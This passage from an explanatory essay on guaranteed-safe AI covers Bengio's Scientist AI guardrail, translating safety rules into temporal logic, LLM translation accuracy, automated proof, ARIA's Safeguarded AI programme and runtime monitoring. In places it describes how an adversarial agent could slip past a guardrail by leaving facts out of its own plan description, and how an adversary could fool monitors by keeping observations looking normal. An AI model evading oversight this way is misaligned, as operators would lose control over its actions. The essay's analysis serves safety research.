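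In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as when it was below 0.1. A guardrail could therefore treat a large residual as a warning, even when the right answer is unknown. But replacing the direct answer with the figure implied by the parts, which averages over latent statements, can make the answer worse. When the residual exceeded 0.5, that figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64 percent of the time for Gemini but only 28 percent for Haiku.

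The test also provides little evidence about small risks. Potash kept only problems in which the correct overall and latent probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, while a guardrail often has to estimate risks of around 1 percent. A coherent answer can also be wrong. Suppose the Explainer never proposes a crack and instead proposes the statement "the pump is new". The Predictor might give that statement a probability of 0.5, and put the chance of illness at 0.01 with a new pump and 0.03 with an old one. The average is 0.02, which matches the direct answer, so that answer is now coherent and the valve still opens.

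### How evidence is supposed to fix the meaning of statements

A system could also give coherent answers while attaching the wrong meaning to its sentences. For example, "The joint is sound" might come to mean that plumbers would call the joint sound.

Bengio and colleagues expect what they call semantic anchoring to prevent this. The same words appear in the hypothesis "The joint is sound" and in every record of somebody claiming it, so the most compact description of the data uses one representation for both. That representation has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and logical consequences from many authors and periods. A hidden meaning that differed from the ordinary one would make the description longer, so it would remain only if it explained enough of the records to offset the added length.

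The pressure towards shared facts can be strong. Suppose 100 sources say whether a chemical is toxic, and each is right 90 percent of the time. A model that treats every report as a separate coin toss needs 100 bits to record them. A model that first states whether the chemical is toxic needs 1 bit for that and about 0.47 bits for each report, or about 48 bits in all.

The argument for the Predictor's accuracy depends on two assumptions about language:

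- Factual latent dominance: with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior typically include unobserved facts about the world, beyond what people said, and these facts play a central part in explaining the records.
- Adequate natural language semantics: with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor has "semantic coverage" of the kinds of statement that matter. It doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically exclude it, and it treats any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty.

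Bengio and colleagues support factual latent dominance by arguing that people's beliefs generally result from how things are, so a model that includes the facts better predicts what people will say. One fact can explain claims in many contexts. Facts also constrain each other, whereas two people's claims can contradict each other and still both be accurately recorded.

As evidence for adequate semantics, they point to the skill of existing language models and to the way people build new sentences out of familiar words. They concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a factual sentence refers to what people intend. They say engineers should test both assumptions in any real system, for example by checking whether its answer changes when someone paraphrases the question.

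Factual latent dominance is plausible, but it doesn't settle what the sentences mean. In the calculation above, "Experts consider the chemical toxic" would save as many bits as "The chemical is toxic" if all 100 sources simply followed expert opinion. The two readings can be told apart only when the experts are wrong and the records eventually show it, as they do for thalidomide. A good learner could work out the difference from the many such cases in the history of medicine and apply it to mistakes that nobody has discovered yet. Whether a neural network would do so is an open question, and assuming adequate semantics means assuming that it would.

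### Avoiding the need to elicit latent knowledge

In the puzzle about the diamond in the vault, engineers need a reporter to translate the predictor's internal representations into language. The Scientist AI's latent variables are already sentences, so an engineer can query the probability of "The diamond is in the vault" in the factual form. The probability that a guard would say so is a different query with its own form. If the semantic assumptions hold, the system will keep the two separate.

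Bengio claims only a partial solution. He says that in the worst case the system might not reveal something it knows, but that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers. He thinks this is enough for safety, because a guardrail can refuse whenever the system is unsure. Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so he would ask about the probability of harm. For example, the statement "The probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is definitely true or false, given the records and the starting weights.

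Bengio and colleagues also prove that confident errors become rare as training continues. For example, the Predictor will almost never assign a statement a probability above 95 percent when the posterior probability is below 90 percent. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The Predictor could still make confident errors on unusual questions, which would likely include questions about a new kind of catastrophe.

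Some of the information in the network may never appear as a statement. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a language model's internal state was not in a form that the model was ready to put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that such hidden beliefs are possible, but argue that a hidden scheme would have to appear in the Explainer's statements or push the Predictor's answers away from the posterior, which training penalises.

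When a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the latent statements would drift. He suggested comparing them with how a normal language model interprets the same words. That would catch gross errors, but a normal model is itself trained on what people say, so it is a poor check on the difference between what people say and what is true.

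### Finding out what is true from records alone

The Scientist AI makes the ascertainability condition easier to meet. Nobody has to find out whether the joint is cracked as long as the Predictor can reliably estimate the probability that it is. The description can also be incomplete. If it doesn't mention the pan handle, an honest Predictor will still account for how often handles stick out over the edge of a stove. The world model also includes variables that represent which statements are recorded, so in principle it can correct for how rarely people write about such details.

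Other statements are harder to estimate because nobody can ever observe whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues include statements about people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs in this group, and a description of manipulation has to refer to all three. The system can only infer how likely such statements are, and no later measurement will correct its estimates.

The estimates can only be as good as the records. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior rather than to what is actually true, and they leave open whether the records contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. For example, a system that had learned everything doctors knew in 1957 could honestly have given thalidomide a low probability of harming unborn children.

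Critics also doubt that a system can learn causes without acting. Records show what happens together, but a guardrail needs to know what an action would bring about. For any two variables *a* and *b*,

P(*a*) · P(*b* | *a*) = P(*b*) · P(*a* | *b*),

so a model in which *a* causes *b* can fit the records exactly as well as one in which *b* causes *a*.

One of Potash's problems shows how records can mislead and what it takes to correct them. Of the batteries that a laboratory had charged slowly, 59.8 percent kept more than 80 percent of their capacity. But the technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer under either method. To find out what would happen if they charged every battery slowly, one has to weight the success rate for each line by that line's share of all the batteries:

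0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526.

The records justify the calculation only under the problem's stated assumption that nothing except the production line affected both the choice of charging method and the battery's capacity. The seven models nearly always handled such problems correctly, though on one problem DeepSeek and GLM each gave the uncorrected rate.

Learning about causes may require someone to act, but the Scientist AI has several ways to get causal assumptions without running experiments itself. Its causal models must respect the order of events, so no effect comes before its cause. The records include experiments by other people. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could also learn from recorded sequences of what any agent did and what followed.

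If two theories fit the records equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues would have the system average over both, without giving it the goal of finding out which is right. This is often good enough for a guardrail. If one theory puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent, the average of 10.5 percent is high enough to block the action. However, the system may keep blocking an action that a single experiment would have shown to be safe.

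Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the related worry that a system that can't experiment will be less capable than one that can. Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate how much it would learn from an experiment, and that a guardrail could reject dangerous experiments. He acknowledged that a system that did this would be an agent.

### What the safety bound does not cover

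Even if the posterior is a good target, training might produce a Predictor that departs from it in a dangerous way. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with always abstaining. They show that at every stage of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior overall, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. *C* limits how much training can multiply that share within a group. For example, if at most one Predictor in a million in any group is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a thousand.

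The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on *C* and *R* being small. Nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and *R* to be small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, for a chatbot to inflict severe psychological harm on 100 healthy users, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If each misjudgment had an independent chance of 1 percent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

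Bengio and colleagues use independent errors only as an illustration, and errors of meaning are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that applied "distress" only to visible crying would make the same mistake about every user who suffered quietly. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error could be dangerous, and their argument depends on such errors being rare.

Several kinds of harm fall outside the bound altogether:

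- mistakes that an honest Predictor makes because it has too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse, and questions that an attacker has designed to fool the system
- the behaviour of agents that somebody builds on top of the Predictor, or of several Predictors that interact

Even with a perfect Predictor, the bound doesn't show that the guardrail would be adequate, because small risks can add up. Ten outputs that each raise the log-odds by 0.5 would all pass a threshold of 1, but together they could raise the risk from 1 percent to 60 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed budget of risk among the outputs. Their assumption that abstaining is the cautious choice also fails in some cases, such as when a town has run out of water.

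Agents matter most in practice because LawZero plans to use the Predictor first to screen the actions of AI agents that other companies have trained. Wiblin pointed out that people could also turn the Predictor itself into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he intends to build an agent in roughly this way. He would train the agent and the guardrail as one network so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. LawZero may try adapting existing models to save money, but its mathematical guarantees apply only to a system trained from scratch.

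Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because an agent trained by someone else to get past a guardrail will always find a gap in it. If the agent also writes the description of its own plan, it can mention the new pump and leave out the repaired joint. The valve will then open unless the Explainer generates a statement about the crack.

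## Turning descriptions into formal models that can be checked

The Scientist AI keeps its statements in English and estimates how probable they are, but a prover needs formulas. Before it can check a plan to open a valve, somebody has to translate the waterworks' rules into formulas that mean what the people who wrote the rules intended. This is the condition of faithful formalisation, and one short rule shows how it can fail: "Chlorine must never exceed 5 mg/L for more than ten minutes."

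### Two formulas for one rule

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about quantities that change over time. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give the standard definitions. A basic statement compares a quantity with a number, such as *c* ≤ 5, where *c* is the chlorine concentration in mg/L. Two operators place such statements in time:

- F[*a*,*b*] φ ("finally") is true if φ holds at some moment between *a* and *b* from now.
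- G[*a*,*b*] φ ("globally") is true if φ holds at every moment in that interval. It is short for ¬F[*a*,*b*] ¬φ.

Without an interval, F and G cover the whole record. With time in minutes, the chlorine rule becomes

G F[0,10] (*c* ≤ 5),

which reads: at every moment, the level is at or below 5 at some point in the next ten minutes. By the definition of G, this is equivalent to

¬F G[0,10] (*c* > 5),

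or "There is no moment from which the level stays above 5 for the next ten minutes", which is closer to the English.

But the person who wrote the rule may have wanted to limit the total time above 5 mg/L to ten minutes in any day. Let *m*(*t*) be the number of minutes with *c* > 5 in the 24 hours that start at time *t*. The rule is then

*m*(*t*) ≤ 10 for every *t*.

Suppose the level rises above 5 for six minutes in the morning, six at noon and six in the evening. The first formula is true because no single excess lasts ten minutes, but the second is false because the total is 18 minutes. A prover will check a plan against whichever formula it is given, but it can't determine which one the writer meant. That depends on whether the writer was worried about long unbroken exposure or about the total dose, and neither concern appears in the rule.

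The daily version is stricter, since an unbroken excess of more than ten minutes also breaks the daily limit. A conservative verifier that has both formulas needs to check only the daily one, though it will refuse some plans that the writer would have allowed. This doesn't help if nobody notices the second reading, and the choice of formal language can make it harder to notice. Ye and colleagues' grammar has no operator for adding up time, so a translator limited to it will tend to write the first formula whatever the writer meant.

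Smaller choices matter too. "Any day" could mean any 24 hours or any calendar day, and eight minutes of excess on each side of midnight would break the limit only under the first interpretation. Meters also take readings at intervals, not continuously. With one reading a minute, the first formula fails only if eleven readings in a row are above 5, so it can miss an excess of ten and a half minutes, which may include only ten readings. Both formulas also allow a nine-minute surge to 500 mg/L, as the English rule does.

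### How accurately language models translate requirements

Few people can write temporal logic formulas, and their time is expensive. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that large language models are now the most common way to automate the work, and that they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

Most of the tests use linear temporal logic. It is related to signal temporal logic but simpler, because time passes in steps and statements are just true or false. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that leading models write grammatical formulas in this language more than 90 percent of the time, but that the formulas have the right meaning in only 44.4 to 86.11 percent of cases. For PDDL, a language for describing tasks to planning programs, it gives a range of 24.8 to 34.2 percent. Each range comes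 from a single study, in which the lowest and highest figures came from quite different procedures.

The figures for linear temporal logic come from *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 36 sentences that five experts thought a neural network would find hard to translate. OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on computer code, translated 16 correctly (44.4 percent), and an open model called Bloom translated five. The 86.11 percent measures Codex and human users working together, after users had corrected 15 of its 20 failures. The tool shows which piece of the formula corresponds to which piece of the sentence, and a user can edit a single piece. For example, Codex turned "whenever a holds, b holds as well" into G(*a* ∧ *b*), which requires both to hold all the time. Once a user had corrected the piece for "b holds as well", the tool produced the right formula.

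*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could turn descriptions into PDDL, using three toy worlds in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Of the task files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent were grammatical and 94.4 percent described a task that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 percent described the right task. The 34.2 percent figure is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after special training. Testing GPT-4o's files only by running a planner would have meant accepting nearly all of them, although most of the resulting plans solved the wrong problem. However, many of the errors arose because the models declared types of object, as other versions of these toy worlds do. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations, so the low figures partly reflect confusion between dialects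 of PDDL.

Real requirements are also hard to translate. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and GPT-4o translated 49 correctly without being shown examples. The model was good at picking out individual facts but often missed timing that the text only implied. In one case, a weighted average had to hold until certain conditions ended it, and GPT-4o left out the "until".

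A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong things. *GinSign* (2025) scored translations twice, first for logical structure alone and then for whether every term also matched the right object in the system. An older translator, Lang2LTL, got the structure right every time. On the stricter test, it scored 73.6 percent for traffic lights, 59.0 percent for search and rescue, and 38.8 percent for a warehouse. At the waterworks, this error would attach *c* to the wrong meter.

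*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows that passing the easy automatic checks is weak evidence that a formula has the intended meaning. Of its system's outputs, 93.7 percent were grammatical, and 86.2 percent also passed tests of whether the formula could be true and whether it ruled anything out. Only 27.8 percent of the outputs had the intended meaning, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed every check were wrong.

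| Study | Material | Translator | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues | 36 deliberately hard sentences | Codex alone | 44.4% |
| Cosler and colleagues | The same sentences | Codex with human corrections | 86.1% |
| Zuo and colleagues | Toy planning tasks | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| Zuo and colleagues | Toy planning tasks | Gemma 2 27B, specially trained | 34.2% |
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | 112 aerospace requirements | GPT-4o | 43.8% |
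| *GinSign* | Three simulated systems | Lang2LTL | 38.8–73.6% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Requirements in context | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Requirements in context | Its own system | 27.8% |

The rows aren't comparable, because the sentences differ in difficulty and the researchers judged meaning differently. Nearly all the models are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

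Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested a newer group of six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model translated 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. They concluded that general-purpose models can now do the task well enough, without special training, to be useful as assistants under human supervision. That is probably right, but 15 requirements are too few to establish the accuracy that a safety case needs. A model that translated all 15 correctly could plausibly still be wrong 18 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model is right at least 99.5 percent of the time would take about 600 correct translations in a row.

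Unit-conversion errors are easy to prevent. Ye and colleagues point out that a requirement such as "above 10,000 ft within half an hour" needs converting before it can become a formula, because the system may measure height in metres and time in seconds. They have the language model pass such conversions to ordinary software, which turns 10,000 feet into exactly 3,048 metres, so the model only has to interpret the sentence. The software can't resolve ambiguity in the wording. "Rises above" could refer to the moment of crossing a limit or to the whole time spent above it, and confusing the two changes the formula.

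### How errors add up

A safety specification contains many requirements, and mistranslating one may be enough to let a dangerous plan through. If each of *n* translations is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them are right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per requirement | All of 20 right | All of 200 right |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 5% | Less than one in a trillion |
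| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misinterprets "until" will do so throughout a document, just as the models in the toy worlds kept adding types. Errors cluster in some documents and leave others with none, so the chance of a perfect specification is higher than in the table. In the extreme case, where the model gets either everything right or everything wrong, that chance is 86 percent at any length. But clustering also makes a bad specification more likely to be wrong in many places.

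A formula that is too lax is more dangerous than one that is too strict. If the formula is too strict, the verifier rejects good plans, and people will notice and complain. An overly lax formula is harder to detect because nothing unusual happens until a bad plan passes.

Errors in the world model can do more damage than errors in the requirements. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose one formula in the kitchen's world model means that every jar has a label, and another means that jar 7 has none. A prover could use these two formulas to derive that the satay contains no peanuts. Software can often find contradictions in the premises before anyone relies on them. But it won't find a false premise that is consistent with the rest, such as one that gives jam as the contents of jar 7.

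### Checks on meaning

The first translation may be wrong, so it needs to be checked. One way is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. This catches gross mistakes, such as G(*a* ∧ *b*) for "whenever", but can miss subtler ones. A fluent translator might turn G F[0,10] (*c* ≤ 5) back into "Chlorine must never exceed 5 mg/L for more than ten minutes". This would match the original word for word, so an engineer who had meant a daily total would approve it. A clumsier version, such as "At every moment, the level is at or below 5 at some point in the next ten minutes", would give her a better chance of noticing the problem. Newcomb and Ochoa had their models explain which part of each formula came from which phrase, and they also suggest drawing the formula as a timeline for readers who don't know logic.

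Examples often work better than explanations. If a program shows the engineer a day with three six-minute excesses and asks whether it should be allowed, she can answer in seconds. When there are two candidate formulas in linear temporal logic, software can find such an example automatically. It converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it, and then searches for a sequence that only one of the automata accepts.

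Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, use this method to check a task against safety rules. If φ is the formula for the task and ψ₁ to ψₙ are the rules, they require

*L*(φ) ⊆ *L*(ψ₁) ∩ … ∩ *L*(ψₙ),

where *L*(φ) is the set of all sequences of events that φ allows. In words, everything that the task permits must also be permitted by every rule. When the test fails, the software extracts a sequence that breaks a rule, and a language model uses it to revise the task. They report that no violations remained on several benchmarks.

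The guarantee is only as good as the rules, which somebody must already have written in formal logic. Another language model replaces the terms in the task with the closest terms in the rules so that the two can be compared. If the task was about free chlorine and the rule was about total chlorine, which is a different measurement, this replacement could hide the difference. More generally, software can find a case where two interpretations differ only after somebody has thought of both interpretations.

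Asking for several translations of a sentence can reveal a second reading. Cosler and colleagues query the model repeatedly, display the most frequent answer and offer the alternatives in a menu. When the translations disagree, the sentence is probably unclear or hard to translate. Agreement is less reassuring, because models trained on similar text tend to produce the same reading. They may all translate the chlorine rule as a limit on unbroken periods of excess.

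Scoring a model on several attempts also makes it look better than it is. Researchers often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If two of a model's five attempts are right, a random choice of three includes a right one 90 percent of the time, since only one of the ten possible choices misses both. A verifier needs a single formula, so extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right one.

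Even telling whether two translations agree can be difficult. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers requirements about what groups of agents can bring about, explains that two correct formulas may use different names for the same fact, so no program can compare them directly. The paper uses a language model to judge whether they match, so the check depends on the same kind of interpretation it is supposed to test. For ambiguous requirements, the paper counts a translation as correct only if it includes every admissible reading. A translator that followed this rule would return both chlorine formulas and leave the choice to the engineer.

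That leaves human review, which is also fallible. One of the sentences in the test set from 2023 requires *a* always to hold, but allows two time steps to recover if it fails. The correct answer, as printed, is ¬G ¬(*a* ∧ X *a*), where X means "at the next step". This is equivalent to F(*a* ∧ X *a*), which is true if *a* ever holds twice in a row, even if it never holds again. A formula that fits the sentence better is

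G(*a* ∨ X *a* ∨ X X *a*),

which requires *a* to hold at least once in any three successive steps. It has the same form as the first chlorine formula. The test set gives the same doubtful answer for the sentence "not a holds at most two timestamps", which could also limit the total number of steps. If experts who choose their own examples can make such mistakes, a reviewer who has to read hundreds of formulas in an afternoon surely will.

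Engineers can avoid much of this by restricting the English they use. Newcomb and Ochoa describe FRET, a tool that accepts requirements only in a structured form of English and translates them into formulas by fixed rules. This makes the translation reliable, but engineers have to learn exactly what each phrase means in FRET. Those who don't can still write the wrong requirement, although a trained colleague can see the error.

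None of these checks can find a requirement that nobody wrote down. A reviewer who compares every formula with its English sentence will confirm that they match, but will have no reason to think of lead.

### Progress in automated proof

Once the formulas are right, someone must still prove that the system satisfies them, and until recently this was the main obstacle. The best-known example of such a proof is for seL4, the core of an operating system. Its creators announced in 2009 that they had proved its roughly 8,700 lines of C code correct, after about 20 person-years of work. The American defence research agency DARPA later used verified components, including seL4, in real vehicles as part of its HACMS programme. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* that these components withstood sustained attack by professional hackers, even in a manned helicopter.

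Machines can now do much more of this work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that DafnyPro produced correct proofs for 86 percent of the programs in a standard test, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in a language that a computer can check. People had translated the problems into that language by hand, so even this result depended on humans to state the problems correctly.

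An untrusted AI can safely do the proving because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Suppose a controller at the waterworks adjusts the dose so that the chlorine level moves towards a target of 3 mg/L at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = −*k*(*c* − 3), with *k* > 0.

To prove that the level stays safe, consider *V* = (*c* − 3)², the squared distance from the target. Its rate of change is

d*V*/d*t* = 2(*c* − 3) · d*c*/d*t* = −2*k*(*c* − 3)² ≤ 0.

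So *V* never increases. If the level starts at 4 mg/L, *V* starts at 1, so the level can never reach 5 mg/L, where *V* is 4. A function like *V* is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a complicated system may take a great deal of computing, but a small program can check the result, and the check doesn't depend on whether the AI that found it was honest. Ammann hopes that AI systems can learn such functions for power grids and other systems where nobody could write one by hand.

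The proof is a few lines long because someone supplied the equation and the limit. No small program can check whether the equation describes the pump or whether the limit is what a toxicologist would want.

### The grading of world models and specifications

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by how much safety they would provide if the rest of the scheme worked:

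- Level 0: there is no explicit world model.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- Level 2: a trained system generates causal models with probabilities, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the causal models.
- Level 4: somebody has proved that the models are sound simplifications of the basic laws of physics, so that they never rule out anything that those laws allow.
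- Level 5: the guarantee doesn't rely on any particular world model, because it holds in all possible worlds.

The scale for specifications runs in a similar way, from having none to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every situation.

Natural language matters most at level 3. Experts can audit the chlorine equation only if they know that *c* is the outlet concentration, that the target is in mg/L, and that the equation assumes a working pump, all of which they learn from sentences. At level 1, people can describe the simulator's predictions in English but can't read how it arrives at them. Although the Scientist AI's statements are in English, it would be close to level 2 because a neural network estimates their probabilities and nobody audits each estimate. Level 4 would require less trust in experts' judgment, but nobody knows how to derive a model of a kitchen from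 particle physics.

The strength of a specification written in English depends on how the English is used. If a language model reads the rule "Cause no harm" and judges each plan, the system's safety depends on a judgment that nobody has proved anything about. If people instead translate the rule into a formula and audit it, a prover can check plans against the formula. A strong specification therefore usually starts in English but can't stay in that form. The semantic sufficiency hypothesis concerns only safety, so it doesn't require a specification at the top of the scale.

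### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple's thesis for it, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which releases an output only after verifying it. One part of the programme would build the modelling tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply both to real problems.

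In November 2025 Dalrymple abandoned the second part. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think commercial models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every team that applied to develop them. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools, covering software, hardware and "more informal knowledge" as well as physical control systems. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

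By May 2026 Nora Ammann had become director and published a new thesis. She writes that the £18 million meant for training AI systems has gone to the tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She lists water and wastewater operations as possible later applications.

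The thesis also identifies where the remaining trust will lie. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit with care. Simple arithmetic supports her. If a verifier approves a plan that then does unacceptable harm, there must have been an error in the checker, the world model or the specification (leaving aside any risk that the specification accepts). The chance of this is at most the sum

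*p*(checker) + *p*(model) + *p*(specification).

Suppose the checker is wrong once in a billion cases and the world model once in a hundred. Suppose also that the specification has 20 requirements, each correct 99.5 percent of the time, so that at least one is wrong in about one case in ten. These error rates add up to about 11 percent. Making the checker a thousand times as reliable would barely change the total, while halving the errors in the specification would reduce it to about 6 percent.

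The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and audit specifications. The tools would translate between informal intentions and formal models, draw out experts' unwritten knowledge, and search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. This approach depends on a version of the semantic sufficiency hypothesis being true, although Ammann doesn't use the term. If people couldn't understand a specification, they couldn't audit it, and proofs would be of little use, however easy they were to produce. But she doesn't restrict the tools to text, and diagrams play a large part in her plans.

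She also suggests that in fields such as climate modelling, epidemiology and economics, where the causes are uncertain, verification may have to establish whether a model is consistent rather than correct. Deciding how much risk is acceptable isn't a technical question, and she wants the people affected to have a say in it.

### The gap between the model and the world

The proof about the chlorine controller remains valid even if the pump sticks open, but the equation then no longer describes the waterworks, and people may drink unsafe water. This is Hatfield-Dodds's objection that somebody must still show that the model matches the world.

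Even for software, where formal models match the real system unusually closely, a model can leave out something that matters. The proof of seL4 assumed that the processor behaved as its manual described. In 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that read secret data by exploiting how processors carry out instructions ahead of time. Models of processors usually left this behaviour out, so a program could be provably secure in such a model and still leak secrets on a real chip. Still, the verified helicopter survived attacks by people free to look for anything the model had missed, and most unverified software does much worse.

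Dalrymple and colleagues' reply was that a world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, and the waterworks shows what this is worth. The proof depends on assumptions such as these:

- The meter is accurate to within 0.2 mg/L.
- The water at the tap contains no more chlorine than the water at the meter.
- The pump delivers the dose that the controller requests.

Engineers can test each of these sentences separately and can often allow for errors. If they prove that the meter never reads above 4.8, a meter error of 0.2 does no harm. Engineers who only tested the finished plant would depend on the same assumptions, perhaps without knowing it. The reply gives engineers a list of things to check, written in ordinary sentences, but it doesn't close the gap.

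A true assumption can also become false within days. Ammann therefore wants monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs. In the designs she describes, a backup controller stands by in case the main one fails, and the proof covers the main controller, monitor and backup together. If the model predicts that a change in the dose will move the meter within an hour and the meter doesn't move, the monitor raises an alarm and the backup can take over. Somebody must also make sure that the proof applies to the system in use, because a vendor may have updated the software since proving it safe.

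Monitoring works best when the first deviation is harmless and leaves time to react. It is much weaker against events that cause damage before anyone can respond, or against an intelligent adversary who keeps the observations looking normal, as the thief did with the picture of the diamond. A monitor can compare only the quantities that someone has modeled and measured, so one that tracks chlorine won't detect lead.
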